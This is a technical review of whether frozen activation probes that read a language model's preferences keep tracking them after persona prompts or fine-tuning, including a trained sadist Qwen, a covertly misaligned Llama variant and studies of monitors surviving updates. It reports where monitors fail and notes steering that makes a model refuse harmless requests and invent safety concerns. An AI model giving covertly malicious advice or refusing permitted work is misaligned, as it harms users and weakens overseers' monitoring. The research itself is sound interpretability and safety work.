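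To rule this out, researchers can apply the frozen probe to the old activations and calculate the correlation r(w₀ · x₀, u₁). This takes no new measurements. If the correlation is already 0.71 with the old activations, a correlation of 0.71 with the new ones is no evidence that the probe's readings have changed.

### Scoring the change itself

A more direct test compares the change in each item's score with the change in its utility:

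r( w₀ · (x₁ − x₀), u₁ − u₀ )

In the four-item example, the utilities change by (−4, 0, 0, 4). If the probe follows the edit, its scores change by the same amounts and the correlation is 1. If it still follows the old preferences, its scores don't change and the correlation is undefined. A constant shift of 3 changes neither result.

Researchers must put the two sets of utilities on the same scale before subtracting them. Further training can weaken preferences without reordering them, which makes the fitted utilities shrink towards zero. If every utility halved, the items the model liked would seem to have fallen in value and those it disliked would seem to have risen. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports that training Qwen3-14B on invented documents about unusual AI behaviour reduced the average strength of its preferences over 500 unrelated items from 65.3 to 33.4, on a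 scale where 0 means indifference and 100 means complete certainty. This corresponds to choosing the preferred item about 67% of the time, down from about 83%.

Standardising both sets solves this problem but can make unchanged items appear to have lost utility. For example, if an edit raises 100 of 1,000 utilities by 5 units, the average rises by 0.5, and the other 900 items appear less attractive after standardising. Researchers who know which items the edit was meant to leave alone can use those items to line up the two scales.

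The correlation between changes can also be high for a useless probe. If the probe's scores after the edit are the noise from earlier, (1, −1, −1, 1), they have changed by (−1, −2, 0, 3), which correlates with the changes in utility at 0.76 because subtraction puts −u₀ into both. The probe's correlation with u₁ is still zero, so researchers should report it alongside the correlation between changes.

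It also helps to separate the tasks that the edit targeted from the rest, as Gilg and colleagues do when they compare changes in the probe's score with changes in the model's choices. After a prompt such as "You adore cheese", the utilities of tasks about cheese should change, while those of other tasks should stay roughly the same. If hundreds of untargeted tasks are included in the same correlation, random error in their utilities can hide a real effect on a few targeted ones. For untargeted tasks, the size of the score changes is more informative than their correlation with changes in measured utility, because even a perfect probe's score changes could correlate only with measurement error.

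Untouched items also help show whether a probe has broken. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* applied a frozen truth probe to its retrained models. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUC for telling real people, companies and places from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On unrelated statements, such as facts about cities, it stayed at about 0.97 or higher, which suggests the model's beliefs had changed and the probe still worked. But the AUC on those unrelated statements fell to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the model read them in a chat setting, so some of the drop from 0.84 to 0.65 may have come from the probe working less well.

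### Does the probe still lean towards the old preferences?

A frozen probe's scores may mix the old and new utilities. If its scores in the four-item example are u₀ + u₁, or (0, 2, −2, 0), they correlate with u₁ at 0.45. That is well above zero and the −0.6 expected from a probe that tracks only u₀, but the scores correlate just as strongly with u₀.

A partial correlation measures whether the scores s still relate to u₀ after accounting for u₁:

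r(s, u₀ | u₁) = (r(s, u₀) − r(s, u₁) r(u₀, u₁)) / √( (1 − r(s, u₁)²)(1 − r(u₀, u₁)²) )

A value of zero means that the old utilities explain nothing in the scores that the new ones leave unexplained. The mixed probe has a value of 1. Gilg and colleagues use this measure for probes moved between prompted characters, where it averages 0.672.

The partial correlation doesn't show how much the scores depend on u₀. Scores of u₁ + 0.01u₀ would also give a partial correlation of 1, because the only variation u₁ leaves unexplained comes from u₀. Regressing the scores on u₀ and u₁ and reporting both weights would show how much each contributes.

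Errors in the new utilities, u₁, can also make a probe seem to favor the old utilities, u₀, when it doesn't. Suppose a probe tracks the new preferences perfectly, the true old and new preferences correlate at 0.6, and repeat measurements of u₁ correlate at only 0.8. Even if u₀ is free of error, the partial correlation between the probe's scores and u₀, controlling for u₁, is about 0.32. The old utilities help predict the scores only because u₁ measures the new preferences imperfectly.

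### Controls

Every comparison should include a control edit that isn't expected to change preferences. For prompts, Gilg and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant." On 200 tasks, the utilities under this prompt correlated at 0.975 with those under no prompt, so adding a prompt doesn't by itself reorder the model's preferences. If a frozen probe fails after such an edit, a change in preferences can't be the reason.

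Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, is a mild control for changes to the weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied frozen safety probes to the same held-out prompts before and after various updates. Quantisation lowered the median AUC by 0.002 to 0.006, while training with low-rank adapters lowered it by about 0.037. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast on Qwen2.5-3B. Probe AUC fell by roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after the model was trained on refusals, but showed no comparable drop from quantisation alone.

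Quantisation is meant to preserve what the model does, so it's a weak control for training. A better control is a second training run of the same length, with the same kind of adapter, on data unrelated to the preference. If the frozen probe does equally badly after both runs, the drop in performance probably comes from training in general. It's also worth repeating the edit with different random seeds. Duan trained three versions of one adapter and found that their median changes in AUC differed by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

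Researchers should also elicit the utilities at least twice before the edit and at least twice after it, because edited models can be less consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow data contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Mixing harmless data into politically slanted training sets restored the models' consistency, so the amount of noise depends on the edit. If repeat measurements correlate at 0.94 before the edit and 0.70 after it, the similarity baseline can't be expected to exceed √(0.94 × 0.70), or 0.81, even if no underlying preference has changed.

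Both sets of utilities need a text-encoder baseline. An encoder probe fitted to u₀ gives an unchanged task the same score before and after retraining, so it can't reflect a change to the model's weights. For a prompt edit, the encoder should receive the prompt as well as the task, since the prompt's wording alone may change its scores. The refit probe should be compared with an encoder probe fitted to u₁, because the refit probe may only be detecting topics.

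Finally, the probe's layer should be fixed in advance using the original model. Tsatsos chose layers using the base model's training prompts, then repeated the test with one fixed layer per model family and got almost identical results.

### Reading the results

Results often fall between the simple cases. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes for something other than preferences while a model trained on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half may mean that the information became harder for any linear probe to read, but the comparison doesn't show how much information the model lost and how much moved to other directions.

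The table lists the main patterns for a utility probe. "High" and "low" are relative to the limit that noise in the utilities allows.

| Result on held-out items | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen probe is close to the refit probe and well above the baseline and zero, and its score changes match the utility changes | The old direction now carries the new preferences | The probe detects something that changed along with the preferences, such as how relevant an item is to the prompt |
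| The frozen probe is close to the baseline, its scores have hardly changed, and the refit probe is high | The old direction still carries the old preferences, and other directions predict the new ones | The refit probe recognises topics, and the model applies its new preferences only when it compares items |
| The frozen probe is near zero on both u₀ and u₁, and the refit probe is high | The frozen probe has stopped working, but the activations still predict the new preferences | Training disturbed the activations for reasons unrelated to preferences, and the refit probe recognises topics |
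| The frozen probe is between the baseline and the refit probe, and leans towards u₀ | The old direction carries a mixture of old and new preferences | The new utilities are noisy, or the probe detects only what the old and new preferences share |
| The frozen and refit probes are both low | A linear probe can't read the new preferences at this layer and token | There were too few items to fit the refit probe, or the information is at another layer |
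| The frozen probe is high, but all its scores have shifted | The probe still ranks items correctly and needs a new cut-off | The model finds every item more or less attractive than before, which forced choices can't reveal |
| The baseline is at the limit set by noise | The edit hardly changed these preferences, so the test can't tell an old reading from a new one | The edit changed a few items strongly, and the many unchanged ones hide the effect |

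## Probes when a prompt changes the preferences

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a frozen probe can fail on a prompted model only if the model represents its new preferences differently from its old ones. This makes prompts the easier case, but a probe can still fail. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a direction for factuality can reverse while the weights stay fixed. A model represented some information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Its representation of information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same.

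For utilities, the evidence comes from one project, by Gilg and colleagues.

### Changing one preference

The simplest prompts give the model a liking or dislike for one subject. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses eight subjects, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject has one prompt in favour, one against, and six tasks written for the experiment. For each task, the author compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the probe's score. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the two changes correlate at about 0.95, and the paper reports the same result for Qwen. Across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, the correlation is 0.65.

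The correlation of 0.95 mainly shows that the probe gets the direction of the change right. Half the prompts make the model favour the tasks more and half make it favour them less, and two well-separated clusters are enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose the favourable prompts raise the probability of choosing a task by 0.4 on average and its probe score by 4, the hostile prompts lower both by the same amounts, and individual tasks vary around these averages with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The overall correlation would be 0.94 even if the two changes were unrelated within each cluster.

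The earlier write-up also describes a harder test, with new utilities fitted under each prompt. These correlated with the old utilities at only 0.11. That is a surprisingly large change for a sentence about a subject like cheese, so tasks on the eight subjects probably made up much of the set. The frozen probe's predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63 and identified the preferred task in 66% of pairs, down from 0.86 and 77% without a prompt. This is still far better than a perfect predictor of the old utilities would do.

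The prompt "You hate cheese" changes the probe's score even though the probe's input contains one task and no choice. This suggests that the prompt affects how the model processes a single task, not only how it chooses between tasks.

Two further designs set preferences against each other. In the first, the prompt is still "You hate cheese", but the task is a mathematics problem about cheese, and Gemma prefers mathematics. Changes in score and changes in choice correlate at 0.86 on the targeted tasks. In the second, the prompt covers both the topic and the type of task, as in "You love cheese; you find math tedious", and a partner prompt swaps them. Over 48 such conditions the correlation is 0.88. These prompts disturb the ranking less, since a model told to hate cheese still prefers mathematics. The old utilities therefore predict the new ones fairly well, though the frozen probe predicts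 them better.

The smallest edit changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. One version ends with "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", and another says the character finds them painfully dull. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's readings of 50 tasks under the two versions. On Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence ranked first of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four, behind a similar task. On Qwen it ranked first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem. The probe is less accurate for the other tasks. Pooled over all 50, its readings correlate with the model's choices at 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen.

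The paper argues that a probe reading only descriptive features would miss the edit, because nine of the ten sentences are the same. But the tenth sentence names the target, so a probe that detects whether a task matches something the text has just praised or disparaged would rank the right task first, even if it did not measure preferences.

### Changing the whole character

A persona is a character that the model plays, and a paragraph-long prompt can set one up without listing what the character thinks of each task. Gilg and colleagues tried fifteen such prompts on Gemma, grouped the resulting utilities, and chose six personas from different groups to avoid testing the same preferences several times. The six are a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist they call "evil", and Aura, which believes that it has experiences and dislikes being used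 as a tool. The seventh persona is the default Assistant, with no prompt. They fitted a probe to each persona's utilities and applied it, unchanged, to the activations of the other six.

The evil persona, the cruel character from the discussion of baselines, is the hardest test because it is the only one whose utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's. The Assistant's frozen probe reached a correlation of +0.243 with this persona's utilities, against a baseline of −0.146, but that explains only about 6% of their variation.

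This result has also changed sign between versions of the project. In the earlier write-up, the default probe scored −0.16 on a sadist with the same name, although a probe fitted on a different villain scored 0.68 on that sadist. The two versions use different tasks, tokens and layers, so it isn't clear what caused the change. The default probe did better on the gentler personas in the earlier write-up, scoring 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive.

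Other pairs of personas provide firmer evidence. When a probe is fitted on one of the seven personas and applied to another, the correlation is positive and above the baseline for that pair in all 42 cases. The mean correlation is about 0.44 and barely changes between layers 25 and 53.

Transfer often works better in one direction than the other. The median difference between the two directions is 0.19, and between the evil persona and the mathematician it is 0.45. The contrarian's probe is the worst of the seven at predicting its own persona and the best at predicting the others, while the slacker's is the reverse. Perhaps the slacker's choices depend mostly on how much work a task involves, which is easy to detect but matters little to the other personas. A probe's accuracy before an edit is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

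The weights of the seven probes have low cosine similarity, with an average of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. As with probes at different layers, low cosines can be misleading, so the probes' predictions are better evidence of whether the personas share a representation.

### How much of the old preference remains

Gilg and colleagues looked more closely at the 30 persona pairs that don't involve the Assistant. They applied a probe fitted on one persona (the old one) to the activations of another (the new one). On average, the probe's scores correlate at 0.43 with the new persona's utilities and at 0.674 with the old persona's. The probe beats the baseline every time, but it still predicts the preferences it was fitted on better than the ones the model currently has.

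The probe's scores also correlate at 0.375 with the utilities of the Assistant, which was not used to fit or read the probe. This is not far below 0.43, which suggests that much of the apparent transfer comes from preferences most personas share.

The partial correlation with the old utilities averages 0.672 and is positive in all 30 pairs. Noise in the new utilities is unlikely to explain all of it. The paper argues that this correlation rules out a probe that reads only how good a task is in general, because the new persona's utilities would already capture general goodness and the partial correlation would be close to zero.

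That doesn't follow. In the earlier example of a probe that reads only what the old and new utilities share, its scores correlate at 0.71 with each set, and the two sets correlate at 0.5. The partial correlation is then

(0.71 − 0.71 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.25)) ≈ 0.58

because the new utilities are an imperfect guide to the shared part. The raw correlations make a better argument. A probe for general goodness should have no reason to favour the old persona, and the real probes clearly do.

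Every persona may also be a mask on one underlying agent, with the probes' scores biased towards that agent's preferences. If that agent were the Assistant, the scores should still resemble the Assistant's utilities after accounting for the old and new personas. They do somewhat, but they resemble the mathematician's utilities slightly more, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. The paper finds no sign that the Assistant has a special role.

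Fitting a probe on several personas at once makes it less dependent on any one of them. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the mean correlation on a persona left out of the fit rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four. The variation explained rose from about 24% with one persona to 50% with four. Researchers who expect a model's preferences to change could fit a probe this way in advance, though they would have to collect forced choices under each prompt.

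How well the probe tracks utilities also depends on which direction it uses. In the experiment that removed one direction after another, the first direction had a median correlation of 0.58 with utilities across 20 changed prompts, and the second had 0.55. The third did about as well on personas with positive interests, at 0.50, but dropped to 0.16 on prompts that invert the model's usual preferences.

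### Could the wording alone explain it?

Gilg and colleagues gave the text encoder the same conversations as the model, including the prompt, to test whether the prompt's wording alone could change the scores.

They took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. They then put a reply that carried out the request in the model's own turn and applied the probe at the end of that reply. Under the default Assistant, Gemma's probe scored the harmful version 4.52 lower than the harmless one. Under the evil prompt, it scored the harmful version 1.15 higher. The encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. Aura's prompt also shrank the probe's gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to flip the sign.

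The gap reverses only on Gemma, at the end of the assistant's turn. On Gemma at the end of the user's turn, and on Qwen at the end of both turns, it narrows towards zero without crossing it. The evil persona's correlation of +0.243 comes from the end of the user's turn, where the probe doesn't score harmful requests above their harmless twins, so the correlation probably comes from other differences between tasks.

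The encoder's gap also changed in the evil persona's favour, by 2.22 compared with 5.67 for the probe. A separate model that did not make the choices therefore produced about two-fifths of the shift from the text. A stronger encoder might produce more.

The encoder's preference for true statements over false ones does reverse when the prompt orders the model always to lie, just as Gemma's probe reverses under lying prompts. At the end of the user's turn, a prompt describing a compulsive liar moves the gap between true and false statements on Gemma from 1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. The effects on Qwen are smaller. For political statements, however, Qwen's probe reverses cleanly between a Democratic and a Republican prompt, while Gemma's shows a large gap under the Democratic prompt and almost none under the Republican one.

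The harmful requests on Gemma are the clearest case in which the probe's predictions change with the persona and the encoder's don't. The lying prompts are much weaker evidence because their wording is enough to reverse the encoder's predictions too.

### Preference or obedience?

Every persona prompt is also an instruction, so a probe could be detecting how well a task fits the prompt's instructions rather than how much the model prefers the task. Under a persona prompt, the two would look almost the same. Gilg and colleagues make several arguments against this interpretation.

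One test repeated the steering experiment under the six persona prompts. The Assistant's direction moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average. Steering towards the harmless task made even the evil persona choose it, against its prompt. If the direction increased obedience, the evil persona should have chosen the harmful task more often, whichever task the direction was added to. But a direction that marks a task as the one the prompt calls for would also pass this test, because adding it to the harmless task would make that task seem to be the one called for.

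The conflicting prompts provide a second argument. "You love math; you find cheese tedious" does not specify how the model should treat a math problem about cheese, yet the probe tracks the model's choice. This result is harder to explain as obedience to the prompt, although a probe that added up the matches and mismatches between prompt and task might get many cases right.

A third argument is that the original probe was fitted without any persona prompt, so nothing in the fitting selected for detecting obedience. The paper concedes that this isn't empirical evidence, since a feature for compliance could correlate with the Assistant's preferences anyway. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem with truth probes. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model complies, the probe may detect the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the true one.

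Steering also affects the Assistant in open-ended conversation, where there is no persona to obey. Steering in one direction makes it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while steering in the other makes it refuse work as beneath it. Neither behavior looks like obedience. The remaining argument comes from personas trained into the weights, where there is no persona prompt for the probe to match.

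Together these make simple obedience an unlikely explanation, though according to the paper they don't exclude every account based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is in its context. A probe that worked by matching tasks to the prompt could still predict a prompted model's choices, because the model usually picks the task that fits the prompt. But it wouldn't work if retraining had changed the preferences instead, because there would be no prompt to match.

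## Probes when further training changes the preferences

Gilg and colleagues tested frozen probes on two kinds of retrained model. In small Llama models trained to play various characters, a probe fitted to the original model predicted the new utilities better than the old utilities did. In a much larger Qwen model trained to be a sadist, the probe failed. (Mazeika and colleagues reported no such test on the model they trained on simulated citizens' votes.)

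### Characters trained into Llama

For the Llama test, Gilg and colleagues used low-rank adapters that Sharan Maiya and colleagues had released for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each adapter gives the model a character, such as sarcastic, remorseful, poetic or loving. One variant is misaligned and gives malicious advice that looks helpful. The adapters were already merged into the weights, and the models received no persona prompt.

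Gilg and colleagues elicited utilities from the original model and each variant on a sample of 1,000 tasks. They fitted probes to the original model's activations on the token that opens the assistant's turn, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. They then applied these probes unchanged to the variants.

At the best of the five layers for each variant, the frozen probe always beat the similarity baseline. The gain was largest for the misaligned variant, whose utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's and at 0.25 with the probe's scores. Both correlations are almost the same as those for the prompted "evil" persona on Gemma.

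In an early comment, Oscar Gilg (posting as gilg_oscar) described the same pattern, with probes consistently doing better than the utility correlation would predict, but said they did less well on characters further from the assistant. Gilg didn't yet have access to the misaligned variant. The later result for that variant is consistent with the comment, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the variant's utilities.

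The paper is inconsistent about the number of variants. It describes eleven characters plus the misaligned one, twelve in total, but names only ten characters, and its chart caption reports success on 11 of 11. According to *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters for each base model, so there were probably ten characters plus the misaligned variant. The paper reports no failures, whichever count is right.

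The choice of layer matters more. The paper's written claim covers only the best layer, which Gilg and colleagues picked using each variant's new utilities. They show results for a fixed layer, 16, only in a bar chart, without giving the numbers. With 1,000 tasks, luck in picking the best of five layers adds less than 0.04 to the result, so it can't explain a rise from −0.14 to 0.25. It could explain a small advantage on a character much like the original assistant.

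Narrow wins could also come from noise in the old utilities. The similarity baseline compares two noisy measurements, while a probe fitted to many tasks averages out some of the noise in the old one. Suppose the true old and new preferences correlate at 0.8, and repeat measurements of each correlate at 0.7. The baseline is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A probe that reads only the old preferences, but correlates with their true values at 0.9, scores

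0.9 × 0.8 × √0.7 ≈ 0.60

on the new utilities. It beats the baseline even though it has missed the edit completely.

This can't explain the misaligned variant, because its old and new utilities correlate negatively, so a less noisy reading of the old preferences would score further below zero. That makes this variant the most informative of the group.

Even so, the misaligned result doesn't prove that the probe's scores changed, since the probe may detect something the old and new preferences share. But scores that closely match the old utilities can't also match new ones that are negatively correlated with them. With a baseline of −0.14, unchanged scores can reach 0.25 only if their correlation with the old utilities is no more than about 0.92. Gemma's probe, at 0.867, would have been below that limit. The paper doesn't report the Llama probe's accuracy on the original model, or the correlation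 between its original scores and the new utilities, which would settle whether the scores changed.

Gilg and colleagues also don't mention testing the probe on separate tasks in this experiment. If they fitted and tested it on the same tasks, it would have partly memorised the old utilities. That would have pulled the misaligned result towards −0.14, so it can't be the reason for the positive score. More importantly, they report no refit probes for the variants, so we don't know whether 0.25 is close to the best a linear probe could do on the misaligned model or far below it.

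### A sadist trained into Qwen

In the other test, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on a single pass through 1,485 examples. Half were replies by a sadistic character. The rest, included to keep the model coherent, were replies on medicine and finance from research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour become harmful more widely. Only half of the sadist examples began with a prompt describing the character, so that the model would learn to play the sadist without the prompt.

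The training worked. When choosing between tasks, the model picked the harmful one 78% of the time and refused 4% of the time. Its favourite topics were now security and legal questions, manipulating models, and harmful requests, while mathematics came last. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within about a point of the original model's, so the training hadn't damaged its abilities much.

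Gilg and colleagues had utilities for 1,207 tasks from both the original assistant and the retrained sadist. At layer 38, the original model's probe correlated with the original utilities at 0.94. Applied unchanged to the sadist's activations, it correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10. A probe fitted to the sadist correlated with the sadist's utilities at 0.71, and with the original utilities at +0.05 when applied to the original model's activations.

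The refit result shows that the sadist's activations still contain a good deal of linearly readable information about its choices, but the original probe's direction doesn't capture it. Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result, although they add that each direction carries a small amount of signal about the other context. For the frozen probe, that signal is reversed, so its predictions of which of two tasks the sadist would choose are slightly less accurate than chance.

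They attribute the lower accuracy of the sadist's probe partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals that add noise to the utilities, but neither reason is very convincing. A smaller test set makes a correlation less precise, not systematically lower, and the retrained model refused only 4% of the time. The model's choices may have been less consistent for some other reason, or its preferences may be harder to read with a linear probe.

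### The missing baseline

The paper doesn't report the correlation between the original and sadistic utilities, so a score of −0.10 could mean different things. If the correlation is about −0.11, a probe that still predicts the old preferences as accurately as before would score 0.94 × −0.11, or about −0.10, which matches the observed result. If the correlation is −0.5, the same probe would score −0.47, so a score of −0.10 would mean that the probe had lost most of its ability to predict the old preferences without gaining much ability to predict the new ones.

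The reversed ranking of topics suggests that the correlation is negative but doesn't show how strong it is, because topic averages can reverse while tasks within each topic keep much of their old order. On Gemma, the prompted evil persona also had very different favourite topics from the assistant's, yet the correlation between their utilities was only −0.146. If the correlation were similar on Qwen, a probe that read only the old preferences would score about −0.14, close to what Gilg and colleagues found.

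With 1,207 tasks, the −0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance, though this is less certain for the +0.05 from the reverse test. If both probes still read the preferences they were fitted on, both scores should have the same sign as the missing baseline. The scores have opposite signs, so either the baseline is close to zero or at least one probe reads something else. Gilg and colleagues already have both sets of utilities for these tasks, so they could calculate the baseline without querying either model again.

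The misaligned Llama variant is the closest match to the sadist because its preferences also conflict with the original model's. The tests of these two models each lack a number that the other has.

| | Misaligned Llama | Sadistic Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 122 billion, about 10 billion used per token |
| Persona prompt during measurement | No | Yes |
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,207 |
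| Layer | Best of five, chosen for each variant | 38 |
| Similarity baseline | −0.14 | Not reported |
| Frozen probe on new utilities | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Refit probe | Not reported | 0.71 |
| Original probe on its own model | Not reported | 0.94 |

### Why the two tests disagree

Noisier utilities after training can't explain the difference. If noise caused the entire drop from 0.94 on the original Qwen to 0.71 on the sadist, it would shrink every correlation with the sadist's utilities by the same factor, about 0.76. A correlation of 0.43, the average between prompted personas on Gemma, would fall to about 0.32. Noise can turn a positive correlation negative only by chance, when the correlation is already near zero.

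Layer selection gave the Llama probes an advantage, but luck would explain only a small part of a gap of 0.35. The frozen probe could also genuinely work at one layer and fail at another. The Llama result would then be real but hard to use without the new utilities, which is why the unlabelled bars for layer 16 matter.

The sadist edit may have been larger than the one that produced the misaligned Llama variant, because it pushed the model towards openly cruel choices, while the Llama variant's malice is covert. But the sadist edit used a modest amount of training, and the Llama variant's preferences also ran against the original model's. Without the similarity baseline for Qwen, we can't compare how much the two edits changed the utilities, and the paper doesn't compare how much they changed the activations.

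The persona prompt makes the Qwen result particularly hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues trained the character into the weights, but they also kept the sadist prompt in place when they measured the utilities and recorded the activations. They therefore compared the original model without a prompt to a retrained model with one, so the failure could come from the new weights, the prompt or their combination.

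A prompt alone can produce a similar failure. In the project's earlier write-up, a probe scored −0.16 on a model prompted to be a sadist. The most useful control for the Qwen test would be to give the sadist prompt to the original model. If the frozen probe scored about −0.10 there too, retraining would explain little of the failure. Testing the retrained model without the prompt would show the effect of the new weights alone.

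The probes may also have failed to transfer because of Qwen itself. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to represent the preferences of different personas along shared directions, while a larger one has the capacity to keep them separate. The results so far fit this idea, since probes transferred on Llama with 8 billion parameters and Gemma with 27 billion but not on Qwen with 122 billion. But these models differ in more than size. They come from three developers, and only Qwen sends each token through a small share of its components. Gilg and colleagues also tested transfer between prompted personas only on Gemma.

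Qwen's frozen probe followed simple prompted likes and dislikes, but the evil prompt didn't reverse the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless replies. Qwen may use a shared direction for small changes in taste and other directions for a character whose preferences are the opposite of the assistant's, but no experiment has tested this yet.

The training methods also differ. The Llama variants came from a separate project that trained many characters with adapters, whereas half of the Qwen data was unrelated to sadism and included to keep the model coherent. Gilg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning installed a preference structure "at least partly distinct" from the assistant's. That is plausible, given how much better the refit probe did. But they report no control run on unrelated data, so the old probe could also have failed because of training in general.

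On the current evidence, the persona prompt and the choice of model are the most likely reasons for the disagreement. The effects of noise and layer selection are too small to explain it. The size of the edit is unknown. The Llama result is good evidence that a frozen probe can predict preferences trained into the weights, and the Qwen result is good evidence that such a probe can fail badly even when a refit probe works.

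### Training a model to prefer a word

Two other studies from 2026 relate preferences or rewards learned in training to a direction the model already had. Neither fitted its direction to elicited utilities, so they are indirect evidence about utility probes.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model is on the right track. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward a system can expect from its current position. They searched for the direction using 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies +1 or −1 to each attempt. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, its first attempt in each later round succeeds.

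Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph written after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the rule. They subtracted the average activation before that token from the average after it, then averaged these differences over all the conversations to get a direction. On 25 rules that they hadn't used to build it, the direction separated the later tokens from the earlier ones with an AUC above 0.95.

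The direction also tracks confidence in other settings. On competition mathematics problems, it distinguished answers the model said were right from answers it said were wrong. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to stop and reconsider.

They then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. To test a copy, they put each word from a list into the assistant's reply, one at a time, and measured how strongly the model's activations at that word pointed along the value direction. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after training.

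The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences. For each preferred word, Jiang and colleagues wrote 20 sentences containing it, such as one about accordions on cruise ships, and placed them in the assistant's reply. The reading for the preferred word changed about 25 times as much (24 in the chart's caption) as the reading for the other 49 words, which that copy wasn't trained to prefer. The ratio is this high partly because the readings for the other words changed so little, so it doesn't mean that the preferred words had very high readings.

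Ten more copies learned to avoid a word. The avoided word had the lowest reading in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. The effect is small, but these copies are a useful control. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning raises readings on text from the training data's domain, so a preferred word's reading could have risen just because the model had seen the word often in training. Familiarity wouldn't explain why readings fell for words that other copies learned to avoid.

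The trained preferences also affected the code the model wrote. When Jiang and colleagues told the copies to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered towards high value. Neutral words had no such effect, and avoided words had the opposite effect.

These results show that a direction found without using the new preferences can respond to them after training, as a frozen utility probe should. But the effect is weak by that standard. After training meant to make the model always pick the preferred word, another word still had a higher reading in nearly two-thirds of trials.

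Another, more basic difference is that the readings rose only when the preferred word appeared in the assistant's own reply, not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering to raise an option's reading in that list didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is.

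A utility probe is applied before the model begins to reply, and on Gemma, steering a task's tokens did change the model's choice. The value direction may therefore respond to the model having just done what training rewarded, without representing in advance which option the model would prefer. A frozen utility probe could miss a trained preference for "grapefruit" even if the value direction responds to it.

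### Rewarding a model in a maze

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reinforcement learning uses directions that a model already has. They trained several models to move through a maze made of emoji, chosen to have no obvious good or bad associations. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, the model moves by exchanging text, as in a text adventure game, and doesn't see the maze directly. One kind of tile gives a reward, another gives a penalty, and each step on the ordinary path gives a small penalty. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, lists the amounts as +20, −10 and −0.1.

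After training, Han and colleagues computed one vector from the activations on rewarded moves and another from those on punished moves, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotions and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Models steered with it gave more negative reports about themselves, refused more, expressed more uncertainty and kept going back over their work. The reward vector had the reverse effects.

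The vectors had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, and Han and colleagues saw similar effects in models with only pre-training. They infer that reinforcement learning attaches new rewards to an existing direction that represents how well things are going relative to the model's goals. The finding held when they swapped the reward and penalty tiles, used other model families and sizes, changed the training algorithm, and trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It largely held with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, makes the same argument.

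The swapped tiles are the most important control. When the reward and the penalty were exchanged, the vectors' effects on self-reports and refusals followed the reward. If the results came from something about one emoji, the exchange should have reversed those effects.

Han and colleagues took their vectors from the trained model and applied them to the untrained one, which is the reverse of a frozen-probe test. A vector computed from rewarded and punished moves in the trained model will naturally distinguish those moves there. To test whether an old probe detects a new preference, researchers would need to fix the direction before training and measure how it responds to the rewarded tile afterwards.

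Africa found the same opposition in only some models. In the later layers, the cosine between the reward and punishment vectors was −0.86 for Qwen3-14B and −0.54 for Qwen3-4B. It was +0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model hadn't learned to solve the maze. The cosine for Qwen3-14B was +0.15 early in training, so the opposition developed as the model learned.

The figure of −0.54 partly reflects how the vectors were calculated. Each vector is the average for one kind of tile minus the average for the other two, which builds in some opposition. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5. To address this, Han and colleagues subtracted only the path tiles, and the vectors still opposed each other.

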